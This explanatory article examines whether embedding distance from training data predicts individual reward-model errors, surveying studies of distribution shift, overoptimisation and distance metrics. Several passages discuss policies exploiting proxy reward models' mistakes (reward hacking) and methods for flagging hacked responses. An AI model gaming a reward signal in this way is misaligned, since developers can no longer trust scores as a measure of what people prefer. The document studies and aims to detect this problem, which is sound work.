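# Does Distance from Its Training Data Predict When a Reward Model Is Wrong?

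## What would it mean for distance to predict a reward model's error?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then use it in place of human judgement, which is slow and expensive. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the standard recipe, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Newer recipes rely more on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but preference reward models remain in use. For example, DeepSeek used them for general requests in the last round of training for its reasoning model, R1.

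A developer can collect comparisons for only a small fraction of the outputs a language model can write, but the reward model has to score the rest too. Its scores plausibly become less reliable as outputs look less like the comparisons it learned from. If that held for individual outputs, a developer could identify which scores to distrust by calculating distance, which takes little compute.

### Learning from comparisons

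The training data consist of preference pairs: one prompt x, two responses to it, and a label saying which response the judge preferred. Most reward models connect scores to labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y' as

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

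Here r(x,y) is the score, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a pair in which the judge preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss, which training reduces, is −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)). The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

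A reward model is usually built from a pretrained language model, which turns the prompt and response into a long vector of internal activations, normally taken at the last token. A small linear layer then turns this vector, called the embedding, into the score. Because the score is computed from the embedding alone, two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. This makes the embedding an obvious place to measure how unfamiliar an output is.

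Once trained, the reward model is used to steer another language model, the policy. The simplest method is best-of-N, which draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Both methods favor responses with high scores, including scores that are high by mistake.

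### Two things that count as error

"Error" has two senses in the literature. One is mis-ranking, where the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the judge liked less. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly. Measuring it requires only labelled pairs, though the labels are noisy.

The other sense concerns the size of the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built an artificial setting in which the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters counted as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and later fell. The gap between the two is how much the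 actual reward falls short of the predicted reward, and it shows how far the policy has exploited the proxy's mistakes.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 300,000 comparisons.

A gold model is convenient, but its scores are correct only because the experimenters define them that way. When the proxy and the evaluator learn from the same human data, the evaluator can share the proxy's mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) raised this concern about their own experiments in *Helping or Herding?* and added a second judge that was not trained on the reward model's data.

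### The constant that comparisons leave open

Mis-ranking and the proxy-gold gap can come apart, for a reason that lies in the Bradley-Terry formula. Add any amount C(x) to every score for one prompt, and the difference between two responses stays the same:

(r(x,y) + C(x)) − (r(x,y') + C(x)) = r(x,y) − r(x,y').

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, proves the point with this argument alone. The probabilities do not change, so the loss does not change either, and training does not favor any value of C(x). Best-of-N also keeps the same response. Many reinforcement-learning methods compare each response's score with the average for other responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels there too.

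A proxy can score every response to a prompt five points above the gold reward and do no harm. Raw variances are misleading for the same reason. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. The models agree completely, since both give a 73% probability that a judge prefers the first response. Yet the standard deviation of their scores for that response is about 3.5, which looks like strong disagreement.

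Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, uses the same penalty and warns that people often overlook it. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a model that takes both responses at once and returns the difference, instead of scoring each response separately.

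Gao and colleagues shift each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average score is zero. One shift per model is enough when the result is an average over a fixed set of prompts. But it leaves in place a separate constant for each prompt, and these constants still have to be removed to identify which individual outputs have bad scores.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the idea of deferring

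Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For a reward model, it can come from users who ask about new subjects or write in another language. It can also come from the policy, because optimisation changes what the policy writes while the reward model's training comparisons stay the same.

The proposal to act on unfamiliarity is almost as old as modern reward modelling. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, noted that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from their training distribution. They saw no principled solution to this problem, so as a fallback they suggested either detecting out-of-distribution inputs and deferring to a human operator, or widening the training data. They also thought the uncertainty estimates of the time were too poor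 to handle unfamiliar inputs reliably.

Some versions of the idea now use a stronger model in place of the human. Xu and colleagues compute an uncertainty that grows with a pair's distance from the training set, and send pairs above a threshold to a slower language model that reasons before it judges. This did better than sending the same number of pairs at random. *LEASH* (2026) uses a distance-based score to decide which tasks a weak computer-use agent should hand to a strong one, and also beats random escalation. The paper also proves that no other rule based on the same representation of the task would catch more of the weak agent's failures, but the proof assumes a probabilistic model in which the score rises with the log-odds of failure. It is an open question whether a similar relationship holds for reward models.

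Beating random choice is a low bar, partly because not all uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Epistemic uncertainty does, and more labels would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real disagreement in the labels, and more labels would not reduce it. Suppose the overall prediction for a pair is 50-50, so the total variance of the predicted label is 0.25. If every plausible reward model gives 0.5, people disagree about the pair and the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If half of the plausible models give 0 and half give 1, it is all epistemic. Distance from the training data could at best track the epistemic part. A reward model will often be "wrong" about a pair that splits human judges, even if the pair lies in the middle of the training set.

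### Three claims that are easy to run together

When people say that distance predicts error, they may mean any of these:

1. Reward models are less accurate, on average, on datasets unlike their training data.
2. As a policy is optimised for proxy reward, the average distance of its outputs from the training data and the average error rise together.
3. Among individual outputs, the more distant ones are more often mis-scored.

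Decent evidence supports the claim about datasets. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) translated English prompts and summaries into French, Spanish and German and found lower ranking accuracy. That is a reason to collect labels in the new languages, but it can't be used to identify which French summaries the model scored wrongly.

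If average distance rises with average error during training, it could help a developer decide when to stop optimising. But this is weak evidence that distance predicts error on single outputs, because almost any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. If responses got longer as the proxy-gold gap grew, length would "predict" error equally well. The KL divergence in the proxy-gold experiments can't substitute for distance from the training data, because it measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and the comparisons may not have come from there.

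Only the claim about individual outputs justifies choosing which ones experts review by their distance from the training data. It is also the hardest of the three claims to establish, and readers can easily mistake good results on the other two for evidence of it.

To illustrate how large the difference can be, suppose a reward model is wrong on 25% of 500 familiar preference pairs and 35% of 500 shifted ones.

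| | Pairs | Mis-ranked | Correctly ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 500 | 125 | 375 |
| Shifted | 500 | 175 | 325 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

Suppose a detector perfectly separates shifted pairs from familiar ones. The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If "positive" means shifted, this detector has an AUROC of 1.0, the highest possible.

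An expert with time to review 500 pairs would use the detector to pick out the shifted half, and would find 175 of the 300 errors, or 58%. Picking 500 pairs at random would find 50%. The detector's AUROC is about 0.56 when mis-ranked pairs are the positive class. It identifies shifted pairs perfectly but is nearly useless for finding errors, and it doesn't help the expert decide which pairs to review first within the shifted half.

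Other statistics can also make a distance score look better than it is. Spearman correlation compares the rank orders of two quantities. It is 1 when they always rise together, −1 when one always falls as the other rises, and near 0 when neither tendency dominates. Suppose the 1,000 pairs are sorted by distance into ten equal groups, and the error rate climbs in even steps from 25% in the nearest group to 35% in the farthest. The Spearman correlation between distance and error across the ten groups is then 1, but the AUROC for individual pairs is 0.54.

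Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by confidence and is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. A reward model that was 70% confident about every pair and right on 70% of them would have zero calibration error, but its confidence would not help identify which pairs it got wrong.

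Detecting shift also differs from detecting error on real data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect shift detector for image classifiers, using 27 shifted datasets and two network designs. Some of the datasets showed only objects for which the network had no label, so every answer on them was wrong. Even there, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because it missed the network's mistakes on familiar images. On images altered by brightness, blur or deliberate attack, it caught a smaller share of errors and also rejected many correct answers. Reward models look more like the case of altered images, because one of the two answers in every preference pair is right, and random scores would pick it half the time.

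Distance scores used in practice can miss distribution shift. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance, a standard distance score, separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them similar embeddings.

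## How much accuracy do reward models lose on unfamiliar prompts and responses?

Reward models usually rank fewer pairs correctly on data unlike their training data, and in most experiments the average loss is between 2 and 14 percentage points. Because guessing gets half of all pairs right, a model that falls from 75% to 65% has lost two fifths of its advantage over guessing. The loss depends heavily on what has changed, and some changes that look large do not reduce accuracy.

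### Translated and scrambled summaries

The early baseline is an experiment by LeVine and colleagues, who ran the prompts, the summaries or both through translation software. Their reward model was built on DeBERTa, a small language model by current standards. The table gives averages over French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Summaries | Ranking accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
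| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Accuracy hardly varied by language. With translated summaries and English prompts, it ranged only from 65.2% in German to 66.4% in Spanish. Accuracy depended much more on which part of the input was translated, falling 6.6 points with translated summaries and 2.0 points with translated prompts.

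One likely reason is that the two responses in a pair share a prompt. Whatever an odd prompt adds to both scores cancels in the comparison, whereas odd responses can shift the two scores by different amounts. A reward model can also often identify a bad summary from the summary alone. Accuracy fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected even when the prompts were completely random.

To vary the size of the shift, they also scrambled the text. Each word had a fixed chance of being deleted, replaced with a random word or joined by one, and a higher chance meant a larger shift. Accuracy fell as the chance rose. The translated text gave results much like text with a 15% chance of a change at each word. (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, attributes the 65.7% to random word replacement, but that figure comes from translation.)

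Calibration got worse and then improved as the summaries were scrambled more. Under light scrambling, accuracy fell faster than the model's confidence, so the model was overconfident. Under heavy scrambling, confidence also fell to match accuracy, and calibration ended up better than on clean text. But you can't tell from good calibration which pairs the model gets wrong. The overconfidence at moderate shift is the bigger practical problem, because modern language models rarely produce gibberish.

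LeVine and colleagues don't claim that random word changes resemble any real shift. They also warn that the labels may no longer hold for heavily scrambled text. If most of the words in two summaries are random, the one people preferred may no longer be better. Even a perfect judge's accuracy would then fall towards 50%, so accuracy on the most scrambled text doesn't show how often a reward model is wrong. Translation raises the same concern to a lesser degree, because the software can blur the difference between two summaries.

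### Detecting the shift from two scores

The same study tested a way to flag shifted pairs. LeVine and colleagues borrowed the energy score from work on image classifiers and applied it to the two rewards in a pair, r₀ and r₁:

S = −log(e^(r₀) + e^(r₁)).

The energy score is high when both rewards are low. In a classifier, the output for a class tends to rise as an image looks more like the training images of that class, so low outputs for every class suggest an unfamiliar image. The energy score separated translated from English data with an AUROC of 63.1% when only the prompts were translated, 72.8% when only the summaries were, and 77.1% when both were. The accuracy losses rank in the same order.

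The positive cases here are translated pairs, not mis-ranked ones, and LeVine and colleagues did not test whether the energy score finds the errors.

The analogy with classifiers is also weak, because comparisons determine only the differences between a prompt's rewards, not their absolute level. Rewards of 2 and 1 give an energy score of −2.3, while rewards of 7 and 6 give −7.3, although both pairs imply the same 73% preference. Two familiar but poor responses can also look unfamiliar, because they get low rewards.

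LeVine and colleagues used the energy score, which needs only the model's outputs, instead of an explicit distance to the training set because developers don't always release their training data. Measuring that distance requires the training comparisons, or at least statistics about their embeddings.

### Moving between preference datasets

Moving to another preference dataset can change the form of the texts, their subjects and the judges' labels all at once, whereas translation changes only the form. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured how much accuracy two kinds of reward model lose when the dataset changes.

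An explicit reward model is the usual kind. An implicit one comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy π then defines a reward relative to the policy π₀ from which it started:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where β is a constant. A response gets a high reward if training has made it more likely.

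Lin and colleagues trained both kinds on one of three datasets: HH-RLHF (human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness), Arena (human votes on chatbot conversations) or UltraFeedback (judgements by GPT-4). They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. Across three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the explicit reward models averaged 76.6% accuracy on familiar data and 66.3% on the other datasets. The implicit ones were about as accurate on familiar data, at 76.7%, but dropped further on the other datasets, to 63.5%.

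But subtracting one accuracy from the other can mislead, because some test sets are harder than others. The explicit models trained on HH-RLHF seemed to lose the least, 3 to 7 points, but they also started lowest, at 71% to 72%. A fairer method is to keep the test set fixed and change the training set. The next table does this for the explicit models built on Gemma-2B, the smallest base model, and is meant to be read down each column.

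| Trained on | Tested on Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 74.1% | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4% | 70.4% | 63.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4% | 58.0% | 77.7% |

Reward models lose 10 points of accuracy on average when they are trained on a different dataset from the one they are tested on, but individual losses range from 0 to 16 points. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranks Arena pairs as well as the model trained on Arena, while the model trained on Arena is 11.5 points less accurate on UltraFeedback pairs than the model trained on UltraFeedback. A distance measure that is the same in both directions can't explain both results. Dataset size may explain part of the asymmetry, since UltraFeedback is much larger than Arena.

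Judges also differ, so a model that learned GPT-4's standards can disagree with the human labels in HH-RLHF even on familiar text. The clearest sign of this comes from the safety pairs in *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test collection that also covers chat and reasoning. The explicit Gemma-2B model trained on Arena was right on 37.7% of these pairs, while the one trained on HH-RLHF was right on 74.1%. A model that merely lacked information would score about 50%, so the Arena model had learned a preference opposite to the labels on these pairs, presumably because chatbot users reward answers more than refusals.

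Lin and colleagues also tried to separate prompt shift from response shift. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same group of people. For response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts, generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 and had GPT-4 label them. The explicit model did better than the implicit one on both tests. The prompt test also changes the responses, because a news article needs a different summary from a Reddit post, so the translation experiment isolates prompt shift better.

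Newer models show a similar but smaller loss. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels. It trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one dataset and tested them on another, staying within a set of three datasets about helpfulness or three about harmlessness. On unfamiliar datasets, the models trained on weak labels fell 5.5 to 8.1 points short of a ceiling set by training on the original labels. The paper attributes 0.2 to 2.8 of those points to the weak labels, depending on the training method. That leaves about 5.2 points that better labels from the old dataset would not recover.

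This loss is about half that in the Gemma-2B table, but the datasets within each group are also more alike. Le and colleagues note that their datasets differ in prompts, response styles, labelling procedures and standards, so their experiments can't separate the effects of these differences.

### New wording against new subjects

The best evidence on whether the kind of shift matters comes from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025). They trained explicit and implicit reward models on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then changed either the wording of the test responses, by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate them, or the subject, to mathematics or code.

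| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, unchanged | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrasing responses in the same language lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 6.5 points, but switching from general chat to code did not lower it. The implicit models also lost accuracy on paraphrased responses, but they were 18 points more accurate on code than on the kind of data they were trained on. Results differed considerably between the two sets of mathematics problems, especially for the implicit models.

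Razin and colleagues checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the meaning. But GPT-4 may have preferred some of the original responses partly for their style, in which case even a paraphrase that kept the meaning could change which response is better.

The results for code and mathematics are harder to interpret, because those pairs may be easier or harder than chat pairs. Each test set has only 200 pairs, so the standard error from the choice of pairs is about 3 points, but an 18-point gain is far larger than that. The language models had presumably learned a lot about code before they saw any preference pairs, so data can be far from those pairs and still be familiar to the model.

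Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 mathematics pairs as training data. The explicit models reached 97.1% accuracy on similar pairs and 98.8% on the RewardBench mathematics pairs, which are worded differently, but fell to 48.7% on general chat, no better than guessing. The implicit models also reached 97% on similar pairs, but only 51.5% on the RewardBench mathematics pairs, close to chance. Both kinds of model had the same training data, base models and test pairs, so how unfamiliar a test set is depends partly on how the reward model computes its score.

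The paper explains the difference by asking what one training step does to the score of a new response. Suppose the step uses a pair whose embeddings are h⁺ for the preferred response and h⁻ for the other, and the embeddings themselves stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, the score of a new response with embedding h changes by approximately

Δr = η g ⟨h, h⁺ − h⁻⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, g is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong answer, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The wording of the new response affects its change in score only through its embedding, so a paraphrase with nearly the same embedding as the original gets nearly the same change.

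For an implicit model, the change also depends on which words the two responses share. Training can lower the reward of a response that means the same as a preferred one but uses different words. In a small test, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer short answers that agree with a statement (for example, "A truthful reply is yes") over answers that disagree. When they reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly.

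Real training also changes the embeddings, so the formula is only a guide. But it supports measuring distance in the embedding, at least for explicit reward models, and suggests that direction matters as well as length.

### Current reward models on new prompts

Public benchmarks provide less controlled evidence because they test reward models trained on different data, some of it unpublished. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are real user requests that had not been released before. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

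New prompts explain only part of the 20-point drop. In most of the new test, the model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pick the good response 73% of the time (0.9³) if its three comparisons were independent. But all three involve the same good response, so they aren't independent, and the format probably lowers accuracy by less than this. Malik and colleagues also made the tasks harder, and they suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark.

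Accuracy varies widely by task even when the prompts come from the same source. The highest-scoring model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4% at recognising the response that answers the question asked, but only 66.3% at recognising the response that obeys a precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u".

*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models adjust to what a prompt asks for. Each item has four responses in different styles, and a language model writes one prompt to request each style. Each response is therefore right for only one of the four prompts. The Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 with 84.1% ranked 68.0% of the response pairs correctly, and four other recent reward models scored between 62.7% and 70.0%.

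A model that ignored the prompt would get 50%, because it would rank each pair of responses the same way under both prompts and be right under only one. So current reward models do use the prompt, but not nearly enough. Insensitivity to the prompt would be a fault in this test, although the DeBERTa model's similar insensitivity to scrambled prompts looked like robustness. A reward model can fail this test even when the responses are not unusual.

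Which language model wrote a response can also bias its score. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank the outputs of their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did, even when the reward models were trained on the same preference data. Familiarity from earlier training can therefore affect scores, and distance from the preference pairs would not capture this effect.

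Mismatch also matters when a reward model is used to train a policy. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy separately with 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine reasonably accurate reward models from the policy's model family, trained on similar prompts, raised its score to about 60. Two from the same family but trained on other prompts raised it to 57.0 and 58.5. Three from a different family had the highest benchmark accuracy of all, but raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

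Those three were also the best at picking the policy's best response out of 16 before training, so they could rank its original outputs well. They may have made more mistakes on the outputs the policy moved to during training, but the experiment didn't measure this, and the cause could be something other than accuracy.

### Does a larger shift cost more?

Like older models, reward models from 2025 and 2026 lose accuracy on average when the wording, dataset or subject changes, and training on a narrow dataset can leave them no more accurate than chance on other data. Within a single kind of change, the size of the change also affects accuracy, as it did with the scrambled summaries.

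The size of a shift does not reliably predict how much accuracy a reward model loses when the shifts are of different kinds. Translating responses reduced accuracy three times as much as translating prompts with the same software. Explicit reward models lost more accuracy on paraphrases of familiar answers than on code, and models lost far more going from Arena to UltraFeedback than in the other direction. Accuracy also fell far below chance for different reasons. The implicit models scored 2% when only the wording changed, while the Arena model's 37.7% on safety pairs seems to come from a change in what counts as a good answer, which can happen without any change in how the text looks.

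These results don't rule out distance as a predictor, because the studies didn't compare accuracy with distance in the embedding. They judged the size of a shift by the number of scrambled words or by the subject of a dataset, and a reward model may represent those shifts differently. For example, code answers could lie closer to UltraFeedback in the embedding than French translations do. Distance could explain the explicit models' results only if code answers lay closer than both the translations and the paraphrases.

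## How is distance measured, and why might it limit error?

To calculate distance, you need an embedding of each output, a reference set of familiar outputs, and a formula that turns them into one number. Researchers have made different choices for all three, and these choices can change which of two outputs looks more unfamiliar. For example, code answers lie closer to UltraFeedback than paraphrases do under some choices but not others.

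There is also a mathematical reason to expect distance to track error. If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, one distance score, the leverage score, gives an upper bound on the reward's error. But this bound depends on strong assumptions. For rankings, it also depends on the difference between two embeddings, which most distance scores don't measure.

### Choosing an embedding

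A language model produces a vector of activations at every layer for every token. Distance is usually measured using the embedding, the vector that the reward model's final linear layer, or reward head, turns into a score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues defend this choice in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). They argue that the embedding should still be useful for unfamiliar outputs because it draws on pretraining with a huge amount of text. The head's weights come only from the preference data, so they are the more likely source of error. This is plausible, but reward training usually adjusts the embedding too.

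Other researchers measure distance in different layers. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a study of how cautious training affects reward hacking, averages the second-to-last layer's activations over all tokens. This average may describe a long response better than the last token does, but the reward head doesn't use it, so two responses can be far apart by this measure and still get the same score.

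*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a technique called an information bottleneck, which adds a compressed layer to the reward model and trains it to keep only information that predicts the preference label. Distance in this layer should therefore not depend on differences in subject or style that don't affect preference. The paper's results suggest that how well distance identifies reward hacking can depend on the embedding. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were outliers in the compressed layer, but outliers in an ordinary reward model's embedding were not a reliable sign of hacking.

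All of this requires access to the reward model's activations, but some reward models give users only the final scores, as LeVine and colleagues point out. One workaround is to measure distance in another model's embedding. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, uses distances from one encoder to rank the errors of separate language models. This assumes that the same inputs are unfamiliar to both models, which may be false if their training data differ.

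### Choosing what counts as familiar

The preference data are the obvious reference set because the reward model learned from them. Zhang and colleagues include both responses from each pair, so even a response that judges rejected counts as familiar. This makes sense for finding errors, since the reward model has had a chance to learn that such responses are bad.

Miao and colleagues measure distance from the starting policy's responses instead. Like KL divergence, this distance shows how far the policy has moved during reinforcement learning, but it compares embeddings rather than token probabilities. It also shares KL divergence's weakness, because an output could be typical of the starting policy and still be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. In their main experiments, for example, the reward model learned from Anthropic's comparisons of another model's responses, while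 the starting policy had learned from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users shared.

A third option is to generate new responses as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did this by having the policy answer the training questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This requires prompts but no labels, and it works even if the developer never released the preference data. But their main reward model came from OpenAssistant, a project that collected general chatbot conversations, so it may not be able to judge an answer just because the answer resembles the policy's usual mathematics.

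### Cosine and Mahalanobis distance

Let z be an output's embedding and μ the mean, or centroid, of the reference embeddings. A prime turns a column vector into a row, so z'μ is the inner product of z and μ. The simplest score is the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance from z to μ.

*Pessimism's Paradox* uses cosine distance to the centroid:

d = 1 − z'μ / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖),

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. It is 0 if z and μ point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The length of z makes no difference.

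Miao and colleagues use Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((z − μ)' Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference embeddings, which records how much they vary in each direction. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each coordinate's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation, then combining the results as in ordinary distance.

These formulas can disagree even in two dimensions. Suppose the reference set has mean (5, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25), so the coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5.

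| Output | Euclidean | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (8, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B = (5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 3 | 0.04 |

A is twice as far away as B in a straight line, but B is twice as far away by Mahalanobis distance. The reference set varies a lot horizontally, so A's deviation of three units is only 1.5 standard deviations. It varies little vertically, so B's deviation of 1.5 units is three standard deviations. B is also farther away by cosine distance, but its distance is small and A's is zero.

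When Miao and colleagues compared the three formulas in their compressed layer, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses from the rest. They also use this distance in a statistical test. If the reference embeddings follow a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This gives the chance that a familiar output would be at least as far away as the one in question. The chance is 32% for A and 1.1% for B, so B is just above their suggested threshold of 1% and isn't flagged. Real embeddings are not exactly Gaussian, so Miao and colleagues discard extreme reference responses to make the remaining ones more nearly Gaussian, but this also makes the reference set look less spread out than it was.

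You can't compare raw Mahalanobis distances across embeddings of different sizes, because the average squared distance of familiar outputs from the mean equals the number of dimensions. In an embedding with 4,096 dimensions, a typical familiar output is therefore about 64 units from the mean.

You also can't invert a covariance matrix estimated from a sample unless the sample has more outputs than dimensions. *Pessimism's Paradox* estimates its centroid from roughly the square root of the number of training examples, which would be about 245 for a dataset of 60,000. A sample that size may be enough to estimate a mean, but it is far too small to estimate an invertible covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions.

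One solution is to add a small constant to each variance. Another is to ignore the correlations, as *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries* does for one of its baselines, but this can hide outliers. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A point one unit above the mean on both coordinates fits the correlation and has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0. A point one unit above the mean on one coordinate and one unit below on the other goes against it and has a distance of 4.5. If the correlations are ignored, both distances are 1.4.

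### Nearest neighbours

Any distance from a single centroid works badly if the reference set has several clusters. Suppose half of the training responses are code near (−5, 0) and half are chat near (5, 0). The centroid is (0, 0), so an output there would have a Euclidean distance of zero and look familiar, even though there are no training responses there.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this. It is the distance from z to its kth closest reference embedding, or the average distance to the k closest. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries* uses it because different kinds of security flaw and different software projects form separate clusters.

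The distance r to the kth neighbour also gives an estimate of how densely the reference data cover the area around z:

density ≈ k / (n V r^d),

where n is the number of reference outputs and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Suppose there are 1,000 reference outputs in two dimensions. If the tenth-closest is 0.5 away, the estimated density is 10 / (1,000 × π × 0.25), or about 0.013. If it is 1 away, the density is about 0.003. In thousands of dimensions, the estimate itself is useless, because a 1% change in r changes r^d by an astronomical factor. But a larger r still means a lower estimated density, so the ranking of outputs survives.

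Low density matters for error only if the reward model's error can change over the distance to the nearest data. Suppose that moving one unit in the embedding changes the true reward by at most L₁ and the model's score by at most L₂. Then the error at z is at most the error at its nearest neighbour plus (L₁ + L₂)r, where r is the distance between them. This upper bound rises with distance, but nobody knows L₁ for human preferences. It could be huge, since changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

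*DistAL* (2026), a robotics paper, illustrates why closeness to training data should not be treated as quality. It penalises a robot's controller for moving into situations far from its training data, again measured by nearest-neighbour distance. But the paper notes that the controller could keep this penalty low by staying in familiar early positions without making progress. A good recovery from a mistake may also take the robot through unfamiliar positions. *DistAL* therefore combines the distance with a large penalty for failing the task.

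### Prediction error as distance

Yu and colleagues don't calculate an explicit distance. They train a small network P to predict the activations T at one layer of the reward model, using only familiar responses. For a new response, the score is the squared prediction error:

α(x,y) = ‖P(x,y) − T(x,y)‖².

The small network should predict well on text like its training data and badly elsewhere. In best-of-N, Yu and colleagues subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from each reward. They call the method "caution" because it reverses curiosity, an older technique that rewards a learning agent for reaching states where such a predictor has high error.

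A simple linear case shows how prediction error relates to distance. Suppose T is a random linear function of some features f, and P is a linear predictor fitted to the reference data by ridge regression. The typical prediction error is then λ√(f'M⁻²f), where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and M is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of ff' over the reference data. This error is large when f points in a direction that the reference data barely cover. But a real predictor is a neural network, so its error also depends on how hard each kind of text is to predict.

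A perfect predictor would be useless because its error would be zero everywhere. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, larger predictors had about half the error of smaller ones but were less useful for choosing answers. Predicting the output of a random network, as some curiosity methods do, worked worse than predicting the reward model's activations.

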